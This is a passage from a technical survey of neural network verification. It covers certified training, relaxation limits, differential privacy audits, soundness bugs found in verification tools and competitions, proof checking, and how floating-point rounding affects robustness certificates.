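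Certified accuracy at this setting has hardly improved. The best interval-trained network that Baader and colleagues cited in 2019 reached 32.04%. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran 300 tuning trials for each method on each benchmark to map the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy. Plain IBP then reached 52.59% on unaltered images and 35.09% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 54.18% and 35.27%. They conclude that progress at larger pixel changes has stalled. At the smaller change of 2/255, MTL-IBP reached much higher accuracies of 79.87% and 64.54%.

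Mao and colleagues also found that careful tuning shrinks the lead of newer methods over plain IBP. In published results on the MNIST handwritten digits, with each pixel changed by up to 0.3 of its range, plain IBP left about 8% more images uncertified than the best newer method. After Mao and colleagues tuned both, the difference was about 2.5%. Their comparison covers only interval-based training, so 35% isn't necessarily the limit for every way of building a certifiable network.

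Most of these percentages are also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly tune their methods on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were almost always worse. The certificates for individual test images remain valid, but the percentages are a less reliable estimate of the share of new images that would be robust.

### Why a tighter relaxation may not help

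Relaxing the network less crudely can tighten a loose proof, but *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proved that a large family of methods can improve only up to a limit. CROWN and similar methods enclose each ReLU separately, using only the range of its input. The tightest convex shape they could use is the triangle between the ReLU and CROWN's upper line. No method in the family can beat the bound from these triangles, even if it solves the problem in its dual form. In the two-input example, that bound is −0.5, which linear relaxation had already reached.

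They then spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best triangle bounds for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they compared the largest pixel change they could prove harmless with the smallest change at which an attack succeeded. The smallest successful attack was consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change proved harmless, and the best triangle bound was only slightly better than the bound from a method that needed much less computation. The relaxed bounds were also well below the exact answers from mixed-integer programming, which suggests that loose proofs caused much of the gap between the proofs and the attacks.

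Branch and bound gets past this limit, and so does a relaxation in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) that still treats one neuron at a time. The two-input example shows how such a relaxation can work. Since x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂. Similarly, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. These upper bounds add up to 2, so y is at least 0.5, which is the exact minimum. The triangle relaxation gives a looser bound because it uses only the range of the sum, not the ranges of the separate inputs.

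Tighter relaxations prove more about a finished network, but training with crude interval bounds often produces better networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues report that IBP training often outperforms training with CROWN or the zonotope-based DeepZ, although both give tighter bounds.

Mao and colleagues summarise the explanations by saying that the loss is rough, discontinuous or overly sensitive. Training moves each weight in the direction that seems to improve the bound, so it works best when the bound changes smoothly with the weights. CROWN's usual rule sets the slope α of the lower line to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 if u is smaller. In the two-input example, l is −2 and u is 2, which is exactly where the rule switches. A tiny change to the weights can therefore move the upper bound on y from about 2.5 to about 4.5, whereas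 interval bounds never jump like this.

Mao and colleagues also measured how closely interval bounds matched an estimate of the exact bounds on each trained network. When the allowed pixel changes were small, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds. Training can make interval bounds tight only by constraining the weights, which leaves the network less able to learn the task. For these small changes, constraining the weights less and using a stronger verifier afterwards worked better. When pixels could change by up to 8/255, the pattern was less clear, and loosening the constraints could reduce certified accuracy.

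### Testing a proved privacy bound

Researchers have developed the two-sided method furthest in differential privacy, where the proved quantity is how much a trained model can reveal about one person's record. Let M be a randomised training procedure. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

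At an ε of 0.21, one record can raise the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.23, apart from a small allowance δ, often 10⁻⁵. At an ε of 8, the maximum factor is nearly 3,000.

The standard procedure, DP-SGD, limits each example's gradient (the change the example would make to the weights) to a fixed maximum length at each training step and adds random noise. A program called a privacy accountant then computes a proved upper limit on ε from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the data sampling method.

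An audit bounds ε from below. The auditor trains many models with a chosen record and many without it, then tries to tell from each model whether the record was there. Let S be the set of models for which the auditor answers "yes". The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of a "yes" when the record was there, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of a "yes" when it wasn't. Substituting these into the definition gives TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and therefore

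ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

With 10% true positives and 0.1% false positives, the ratio is about 100 and its logarithm is about 4.6. These rates refute any claim that ε is below 4.6.

However, the auditor has only estimates of the rates. If 100 of 1,000 models with the record get a "yes" and 1 of 1,000 without it does, the true false positive rate could easily be several times higher. At 95% confidence, these counts support a lower bound of only about 2.7. With 100,000 models of each kind and the same rates, the bound rises to about 4.4.

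An audit can only disprove a privacy claim, not prove it. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited Backpropagation Clipping, a published training method. Its developers claimed an ε of 0.21 at 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, which beat earlier results by a factor of 30. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled image with a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They guessed that a model had been trained on that image whenever its loss on the image was below 2.64. This gave 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives, which puts ε above 2.79 with near certainty.

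The cause was a coding mistake that divided the largest possible effect of one example by the batch size, which earlier steps had already taken into account. The batch size was 4,096, so the noise was too small by that factor. Adding the right amount of noise made the models much less accurate. An audit with 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to reject the claim at 99% confidence.

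That bug was enormous. To catch smaller ones, an audit's estimate has to come close to the proved value, which is difficult when the auditor sees only the finished model. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) let the auditor see every training step and insert a chosen gradient, called a canary. Because each step then provided an observation, they needed only two training runs instead of thousands.

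They also made use of the fact that DP-SGD's noise follows a normal distribution. In that case a single number μ describes every combination of error rates that an attack can achieve, and an attack's own rates show that

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) + Φ⁻¹(TPR) − 0.

The 0 is the average score without the canary, on a scale where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and μ is how far the canary shifts that average. For the rates of 10% and 0.1%, μ is at least 1.81. If the noise is normal and δ is 10⁻⁵, this corresponds to an ε of about 8.8, compared with 4.6 from the general formula. The larger value depends on the noise being normal, which the auditor should check in the code.

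Nasr and colleagues measured lower bounds of 5.80 to 7.14 for a proved ε of 8, depending on the dataset, the network and the statistical method. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, came fairly close to the proved value using only the finished model. The proof holds for any starting weights, so they chose the worst ones they could construct. They measured lower bounds of 6.95 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 4.96 on the full dataset for a proved ε of 10.

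Even two training runs are too many for some models. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke et al., 2023) describes an audit that needs only one. The auditor prepares many canaries, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, and later guesses the results. If δ is 0, differential privacy limits the chance of guessing each toss correctly to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for an ε of 1. Getting 900 of 1,000 guesses right would therefore refute a claim that ε is 1.

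In many of these audits, the auditor tries several thresholds for separating "yes" from "no" and reports the one that gives the highest bound. This is the same statistical mistake as testing 20 networks and reporting only the luckiest result. Tramèr and colleagues avoided it by choosing their threshold on separate models, which they then discarded. Nasr and colleagues didn't, and acknowledged that their bounds were technically invalid.

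Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect. In simulations where they knew the true value, bounds at 95% confidence exceeded it in up to 19.4% of audits, when the rate should have been at most 5%. They then reran several published audits. The table shows their average results for three, including a 2020 audit by Jagielski and colleagues that had chosen its threshold correctly.

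| Audit | What the auditor sees | Proved ε of 1: original method, best valid method | Proved ε of 8: original method, best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Finished model | 0.15, 0.20 | 0.94, 1.10 |
| Steinke and colleagues | Every step of one run | 0.55, 0.36 | 3.57, about 3.1 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Every step | 0.54, 0.04 | 6.83, 5.38 |

The corrected figures may be too low. In the simulations, the valid methods gave figures above the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits, although 5% would have been acceptable, so part of the drop from 6.83 to 5.38 is probably excess caution. For a regulator who might accuse a company of breaking a promise, a figure that is too low is better than one that is too high.

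Newer audits are closing the gap in other ways. The one-run audit in *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reaches 63% to 84% of the proved value. With 100 canaries, it gives tighter bounds than competing methods do with nearly 2,500, and it detects coding errors that they miss. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes looking partly inside programs that chain many private components together, because an audit of the final output can't easily locate a fault.

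The remaining gap also depends on what the proof assumes an attacker can see, according to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), so some of it may not come from loose proofs or weak attacks. If the proof allows for an attacker who sees every intermediate model but the auditor sees only the last one, the proof and the audit bound different quantities, and no improvement to the audit is guaranteed to close the gap.

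### When tightness is worth its cost

A loose bound still provides assurance if it is sound and meets the requirement. Suppose a regulator requires an ε of at most 10, and a company proves 8 but can measure only 1.1 by attacking its model. The company complies, and a tighter proof wouldn't change that. It shouldn't advertise an ε of 1.1, because a better attack could raise that measurement. If the proof and the code are right, no attack can raise it above 8.

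A tight bound can still be too weak to offer much reassurance. With an ε of 8, for example, the definition would permit an attack that identifies 30% of the people in a dataset while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 people outside it.

Tightening the proof helps most when the required bound lies between the proven bound and the true value. As Nasr and colleagues note, adding up the ε of every step of DP-SGD gives totals far above 10,000 for accurate networks, which is too large to guarantee any useful privacy. A tighter analysis proves values below 10 for the same procedure. Researchers had to do this analysis only once, and every later user can get a meaningful guarantee without adding more noise and losing accuracy.

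Strengthening the attack is most useful when the audit is meant to catch bugs. If a correct program has a proved ε of 8 and the audit typically measures 1.1, a faulty program could leak several times as much as it should and still pass. An audit that typically measures 6 would detect a much smaller fault.

Giving a verifier more time often adds little. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, their comparison of training methods gave the same result. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208. A researcher comparing methods can accept a few more unresolved images, but an engineer with one unresolved property of an aircraft controller has a better reason to let the verifier run for another week.

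## Checking that the verifier is correct

Even if a verifier's algorithm has been proved sound, a bug in the program that implements it can make the program report a false property as proved. The bug could be in how the program reads the network and the property from files, handles the many types of layer or calls third-party libraries.

A counterexample is easy to check, but a verdict that the property holds has no equally simple test. VNN-COMP's organisers can penalise a wrong verdict of this kind only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the wrong verdict earns the same points as a correct one. The check is therefore weakest on the hardest properties, where only one tool reaches a verdict.

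### A perfect score in 2023

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports results for a benchmark that used small vision transformers. The verifier Marabou declared all 200 properties proved, while α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, proved only 79. Nobody found a counterexample to any of the 200.

According to a note added to the results after the competition, Marabou's verdicts had a soundness problem caused by an issue in the commercial solver Gurobi. Individual verdicts may still be correct. α,β-CROWN had proved 79 of the properties by other means, but Marabou's verdict was the only evidence for the remaining 121.

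The problem did not show up in the competition's own error count, which lists 35 wrong results each for NeuralSAT and NNV, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Marabou. Marabou got 100 of its 594.1 points from the perfect score, and without them it would have come fourth instead of second.

NeuralSAT's 35 errors occurred because it parsed the constraints in the property files incorrectly. A verifier with this fault may give a correct proof of the wrong property. A footnote places these errors in the database and video-streaming benchmark, but the detailed results list all 35 under the traffic-sign benchmark.

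### Counterexamples planted in advance

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers without relying on other verifiers. They trained networks to fail at chosen inputs, so they knew in advance that certain properties were false. Each network classifies 20 random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. Ten have a planted counterexample nearby and the other 10 do not, so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

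A planted counterexample is useful only if it is hard to find. Verifiers usually start with a quick attack, and if that succeeds, the proof code never runs. Zhou and colleagues therefore placed each counterexample near a corner of the allowed region, changing every input number by 98% to 100% of the permitted amount. They then trained the network with two competing aims:

1. At the planted input, the wrong label should score slightly higher than the right one. The training stops pushing once the lead reaches 0.01, because a larger lead makes the counterexample easier to find.
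2. Everywhere else in the region, the network should give the right label. An attack searches for new failures in each round of training, and the network learns from the last 300 attack results for each input.

Both details mattered in tests on one network design. Training only on the latest attack result left no counterexamples hidden. Without the cap on the lead, about 10% or fewer stayed hidden, compared with 58% to 100% with the cap.

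After training, Zhou and colleagues ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample if an attack succeeded in its region. This left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, spread across 26 networks of nine designs. In two networks they examined closely, changing each number in a counterexample by less than 0.001 was on average enough to restore the right label.

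They tested four verifiers, and three produced false proofs. The fourth, PyRAT, produced none, but it could not run the transformers. The table shows where the other three went wrong.

| Verifier | Network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Two networks with average pooling | 10 of 10 when splitting on ReLUs, 7 of 10 when splitting inputs |
| NeuralSAT | The same two networks | 10 of 10 when splitting on ReLUs, 4 of 10 when splitting inputs |
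| Marabou, 2023 version | Two vision transformers | 19 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One network with the tanh activation function | 10 of 10 |

The first two verifiers shared a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library they both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and replaces the values in each window with their average. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. In these networks it moved by a different distance, so the library computed bounds for a different layer without raising an error. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

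Agreement between tools can be weak evidence when they share code. If two programs each produce false proofs for 1% of properties, they will both be wrong on only 0.01% when their errors are independent, but on 1% when all the errors come from a shared library. An assessor who wants a second opinion should check which libraries and solvers the two tools have in common.

Marabou's errors on transformers support the suspicion about its perfect score in 2023. Its developers thought the errors might come from the way it used Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but Zhou and colleagues say the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version produced no false proofs in these tests, but it no longer supported transformers.

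### How large a bug the benchmark can detect

Zhou and colleagues also inserted bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and made them more severe until a false proof appeared. One bug shrank the input region and the bounds inside the network, and neither tool gave a false proof until the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network. Another bug randomly discarded subproblems that branch and bound creates, and it had to discard 38% to 45% of them to cause a false proof.

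They present these results as evidence that the benchmark works, but the results also show that it can miss a serious bug. A verifier that ignored a quarter of its subproblems would have passed on all four networks in this experiment, and such a bug would be unacceptable in a tool that certifies aircraft software.

The likely reason is that these networks are hard to verify. Shrinking the region by 10% removes the planted counterexample, but the tool still has to prove the property on the rest of the region and may run out of time. It may also run out of time when it wrongly discards subproblems. Each split creates two new subproblems, so if the tool discards a quarter of them, 1.5 remain on average and the list can keep growing. The search ends within the time limit only if the tool discards nearly half or can prove many of the rest. A timeout doesn't count as a false proof, so the bug goes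 undetected. Easier networks might expose smaller bugs, but Zhou and colleagues would first have to keep the planted counterexamples hidden in those networks.

### Wrong verdicts under two rules

Even when a tool supplies a counterexample, it can be hard to tell whether it is valid. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded the network's calculations differently. They therefore scored the contest twice, first requiring each counterexample to violate the property with no tolerance when run on their own machine, then allowing it to miss by up to 10⁻⁶.

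| Tool | Wrong results, no tolerance | Wrong results, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

These counts also include any tool that reported a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no wrong results under either rule.

The tools gave the same answers in both columns, but the second rule accepted more counterexamples, and any verdict that contradicted one counted as an error. Each tool lost exactly as many proofs as it gained errors. SobolBox fell from 1,122 proofs to 740, and those 382 lost proofs account for 88% of all the added errors. This is unsurprising, because SobolBox's "holds" verdicts are unsound by design.

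A tolerance can also make a correct proof count as wrong. Suppose the property is that a margin stays above 0, and its true minimum is 0.0000005. The property holds, and a sound verifier may prove it. But under the second rule, an input with that margin counts as a counterexample, and the verifier loses 150 points for a correct answer. The 437 may therefore include correct proofs, and the 55 leaves out any false proof for which no tool found a counterexample, so neither number is an exact count of false proofs.

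Ladner and colleagues introduced a compromise for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie within the allowed set, with no tolerance, and the organisers run it with fixed software versions. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers cannot use its counterexample to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary can still depend on how the computer rounds.

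Under the new rule, Agate had 955 wrong results, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. Agate's developer partly blames a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. For an assessor, an invalid counterexample is less serious than a false proof, because running the network on it immediately reveals the error. Error counts that combine invalid counterexamples with false proofs are therefore a poor measure of how far to trust a tool's proofs.

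Vibecheck, the runner-up built with an AI coding tool, had no wrong results. That is encouraging, but so was Marabou's record in 2023.

### Tests with known answers

Benchmarks with known answers are the easiest remedy to adopt, because they work on any verifier and need no access to its code. Examples include SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, the benchmark of encoded logical formulas.

The competition includes both benchmarks, but its 2026 report still lists scoring against known answers as an idea to explore. In 2025, the public description of its SoundnessBench instances also said that every one had a counterexample, so developers could tell that any "holds" verdict was a bug. Such a benchmark can still catch honest mistakes, but it is less useful for checking a tool that its developers have tuned to pass.

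If a stronger attack finds the planted counterexamples, the benchmark's designers have to train new networks against that attack. They also need to add networks with new types of layer, since a test without average pooling could never have exposed the bug in auto_LiRPA.

A developer can also check a verifier's intermediate results. ACT, another 2026 entrant, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside it lie within the ranges the verifier computed. If the verifier computes an upper bound of 1.2 for a unit and a sample gives 1.5, the bound is wrong, even if the final verdict is right. This check takes little more computation than running the network, but it would miss a bug that discards subproblems and computes correct ranges for the rest. ACT had 10 wrong results in 2026.

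### Proofs for an independent checker

Proof production protects users from some of the verifier's bugs, even if testing has not found them. The verifier outputs a proof for each property, and a much simpler program checks it. If a bug leads the verifier to a false conclusion, the checker should find a step in the proof that does not follow.

Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz added this to Marabou in 2022, using Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, the lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction, such as 2.5 ≤ 2. The solver may need a long search to find the weights, but the checker only has to compute the sum.

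In the earlier two-input example, the solver split the problem into three cases and found a contradiction in each. In the case where z₁ and z₂ are both at least 0, a counterexample would need 2x₁ ≥ 2.5. The proof multiplies the inequality x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 to get 2x₁ ≤ 2, and the two bounds together imply the contradiction 2.5 ≤ 2.

The proof consists of two splits and about a dozen multipliers. The checker confirms that the three cases cover every possibility and that each sum gives a contradiction. It also needs a justification for any bound the proof uses, such as the upper limit of 2 on each ReLU's output. The check doesn't depend on how the solver chose the splits or found the multipliers.

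For larger networks, the proof's size and the time to check it both grow with the number of cases. A rough estimate for an ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters, shows the scale. If each case needs 1,000 multipliers of 8 bytes, a proof with a million cases takes up 8 gigabytes. Checking a case takes roughly one multiplication per parameter, so at a billion multiplications a second, a million cases take about 13 seconds. If using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors makes the checker 1,000 times slower, they take about 3.6 hours.

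A proof can be much smaller if it records only the splits. Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, who also developed NeuralSAT, use this idea in a proof format intended for several verifiers. A million cases need just under a million splits, and two bytes are enough to identify the ReLU in each, so the proof is about 2 megabytes. But the checker has to find every contradiction itself. At a tenth of a second per case, that would take about 28 hours on one processor, although many processors could share the work.

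On the ACAS Xu networks, Isac and colleagues found that Marabou could produce proofs in almost all cases with little extra running time. Most competition benchmarks are harder, and proof-producing verifiers have not supported every method that fast verifiers use.

One such method is abstraction, which replaces a network with a simpler one whose behaviour bounds the original's. In the two-input example, ReLU(z₂) is at most 2. Replacing it with 2 gives the simpler network y′ = 0.5 − ReLU(z₁), whose output is never above y, so any lower bound on y′ also holds for y. Here y′ is at least −1.5, which proves that y > −2 but not that y > 0.

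*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2026) divides the proof for such a method into two parts. One part proves the property for the simpler network, which existing proof-producing verifiers can do. The other proves that the simpler network bounds the original, and the paper proposes the first method for producing formal proofs of this. It describes the work as preliminary.

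Zhou and colleagues object that proof production works only for the verifier it was built into, so it cannot test most others. A common proof format would reduce this problem, but developers would still have to make each verifier write the proofs. VNN-COMP's organisers describe requiring proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal.

### Formally verified certifiers

A checker is also a program and may have bugs. Because it is small, developers can try to prove its code correct. Remi Desmartin and colleagues rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, a system that combines a programming language with a theorem prover. Their version uses exact arithmetic, which removes rounding errors from the check but makes it slower.

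Developers can also prove the correctness of the program that issues the certificates. James Tobler, Hira Syeda and Toby Murray did this in 2025 for a simple kind of robustness certifier, using the verification language Dafny. Their certifier uses an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change. If moving the input by a distance of 1 changes the margin by at most 4, and the margin is 2.5, the label cannot change within a distance of 0.625.

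They showed that earlier, unverified programs of this kind could issue false certificates. One reason was that the programs estimated the limit by power iteration, which applies a layer's weights to a list of numbers repeatedly to measure how much they stretch it. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a number too small to be a valid limit, and the certificate can then be false even though the formula is sound. If the true limit in the example were 6 and the program stopped at 4, the label would be guaranteed only within 0.417, but the program would still certify 0.625.

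Building a verified certifier takes a lot of skilled work, and developers have to extend the proof whenever they add a new type of layer or a new optimisation, so they tend to choose simple methods, which often give looser bounds. For a fast verifier that changes every year, it may be more practical to verify only a small checker for its results.

### What each remedy leaves trusted

| Remedy | Main cost | What an assessor still has to trust |
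|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with known answers | Building new test networks as attacks and layer types change | All code that the tests do not exercise, and that any remaining bug is too small to matter |
| Comparing computed ranges with sample runs | A few extra runs of the network | That no reachable value outside the samples breaks the ranges, and that the tool covered every case |
| Proofs for an independent checker | Storage, checking time and limits on which methods the verifier can use | The checker, its arithmetic and the way it reads the network and property |
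| A formally verified checker or certifier | Expert labour, slower arithmetic and sometimes looser bounds | The formal definition of correctness, the proof tool, the compiler and the hardware |

All of these remedies still depend on reading the property correctly. If a checker misreads a file the same way the verifier does, it will accept a valid proof of the wrong property. The competition's original property format made misreadings more likely, because it had no precise grammar and each team wrote its own program to read it. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers in several programming languages. This should prevent many misreadings, but a bug in a shared parser would affect every tool that uses it, and comparing those tools would not reveal it.

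## Checking that the deployed network is the one that was verified

Even a correct proof can fail to hold for the deployed network, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. The rounding errors depend on the number format, the processor, the software library and sometimes the number of other requests the server is handling. They are usually tiny, but they matter when the proved margin is also tiny, when the number format is coarse, or when someone has chosen the weights to exploit them.

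### Why the order of addition matters

Single precision, the standard 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but just above that only the even ones. The number 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule rounds it down to 2²⁴. A computer that works from left to right therefore gets 0 for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The exact answer is 1, which the computer would get if it subtracted before adding the 1.

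Each unit in a neural network adds up a list of products, often hundreds or thousands of them. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines an order of addition as a sequence of steps, each of which replaces two numbers in the list with their rounded sum. Ten numbers can be added in about 34 million such orders, even if we count sequences as the same when they differ only by swapping steps that don't affect the result.

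Hardware and software both affect the order in which a GPU adds numbers, as Cankaya (2026) explains in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. NVIDIA's tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying tables of numbers, add products in small groups. The chip's design fixes the group size, which is eight for one 16-bit format on the A100. Software determines how the groups are combined by selecting a kernel, a small GPU program for one operation, according to the library version, the number format and the sizes of the tables. Some kernels use split-K, which *LLM-42* (2026) describes as dividing a long sum among several parts of the processor and adding the partial results at the end.

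Batch size matters because servers process several users' requests together. A different number of requests changes the sizes of the tables, which can change the kernel or the number of parts in a split. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example of code in which the batch size determines how many parts a sum is split into. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers in a language model because the server was busier the second time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks and therefore the text that follows. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) cites evidence that outputs can diverge considerably even when the model always picks the most likely token.

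This variation disappeared when Cankaya fixed the GPU model, the software, the number format, the number of GPUs sharing each layer and the batch size. Repeated runs then agreed to the last bit, even on different physical cards of the same model. The results depended on how many other requests were in the batch but not on their content. Major updates to the kernel library changed the values inside the network by 1% to 5%.

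The exception was a kernel for compressed weights, whose results differed from run to run because parallel parts of the program add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. With other kernels, an operator can describe the environment with a short list of facts, of which only the batch size changes from one pass to the next.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact real-number output, and practically sound if its bounds contain whatever the deployed network computes in any environment where it may run. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

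An interval program that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up produces bounds that contain the exact result. These bounds also contain the deployed network's result if the network uses the same number format and order of operations. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) gives an example in which the order differs. Double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps 53 significant bits, so a deployed network that adds 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 from left to right gets 2⁵³. A verifier that adds the two 1s first gets exactly 2⁵³ + 2 for both its lower and upper bounds. Its interval contains the exact result but not the deployed network's result.

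The verifier would have avoided this error by adding from left to right, which gives the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4. But the order the deployed network will use may be unknown, and all but short sums have too many possible orders to try. Szász and colleagues therefore argue that practical soundness takes much more computation than theoretical soundness.

They also tested well-known verifiers on networks whose behaviour depended on the environment, such as the precision or the order of addition. Every verifier missed at least one of these networks. One network was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at another. Guessing among ten labels would be right 10% of the time, so the network was systematically wrong at the second precision. A customer who tested it only at the first precision would not have discovered this.

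A network behaves this badly only if someone designs it to, but rounding can also invalidate certificates for ordinary networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard efficiently found inputs that disproved the verdicts of two verifiers. They searched for inputs almost exactly at the edge of the region where the label stays the same, because even a tiny error there can change the label. The same sensitivity is why some counterexamples in the 2025 competition worked on one machine but not on another.

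### A margin that covers every order

An assessor doesn't need to know the order of addition if the certificate has enough margin for all of them. In single precision, each addition multiplies the exact result by 1 + δ, where δ is at most u = 2⁻²⁴ in size, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In a sum of n terms, each term goes through at most n − 1 additions, whatever the order. The total error is therefore at most

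((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

For 1,000 terms, the first factor is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the formula gives an error bound of about 4, and the actual error is 1.

In a network, each term is itself a rounded product, so the exponent becomes n. If the absolute values of 1,000 products add up to 50, the computed sum is within about 0.003 of the exact one. A margin is the difference between two such sums, so rounding in the last layer can shift it by up to about 0.006.

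Errors from earlier layers can grow much larger before they reach the output. If ten layers each double any error they receive and add 0.001 of their own, the final error can reach 1.023. If the layers pass errors on without enlarging them, the final error is at most 0.01.

The check requires a bound E on the rounding error in the margin. E must hold for every input in the certified set and for any order of arithmetic operations. The assessor accepts the certificate only if the proved lower bound on the exact margin is greater than E. A lower bound of 0.4 passes if E is 0.01 and fails if E is 1.023.

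This answers Szász and colleagues in principle. The verified label's exact margin is above E, and rounding can shift it by at most E, so the computed margin stays positive and every environment the bound covers gives the image the same label. If E covers both precisions, the network with accuracies of 98.11% and 0.11% therefore cannot have a certified accuracy above 0.11%.

The bound applies only to environments that round as the formula assumes. According to Cankaya, tensor cores cut off the low digits of the products in a group instead of rounding each addition to the nearest number. Results from NVIDIA's circuits for exponentials and square roots can also differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last digit. An assessor needs a separate bound for such hardware, even though the order of addition no longer matters.

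### What the margin costs

Toby Murray, who worked on the formally verified certifier described earlier, has added rounding to that kind of certificate. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certifies an input x within a distance ε if, for every rival label,

m(x) − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here m(x) is the margin that the network computes at x, and L is the most that the exact margin can change when the input moves by a distance of 1. E₁ bounds the rounding error at x, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε of x. Both are necessary because the program starts from a rounded margin at x and has to guarantee a rounded margin elsewhere. In the earlier example, where the margin is 2.5 and L is 4, setting E₁ and E₂ to 0.05 each reduces the certified distance from 0.625 to 0.6.

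L usually overestimates how much the margin changes, and this slack might have been enough to absorb rounding errors. Murray tested this on three ordinary image classifiers in single precision. He found false certificates, but only for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, he found no image that disproved a test image's certificate.

He then altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered MNIST classifier still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The original certifier, which assumes exact arithmetic, certified this classifier on 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and Murray found that at least 24 of those certificates were false. On the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false. An assessor who trusts the developer can therefore worry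 much less about single-precision rounding than one who receives the weights from an unknown supplier.

Murray's new certifier rejected every false certificate he had found. On the altered networks it certified nothing at the usual distances, so it presumably also rejected many valid certificates. To show how much certification was lost on ordinary networks, the table gives the share of test inputs that were both correctly classified and certified.

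| Task | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS particle-physics records | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
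| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

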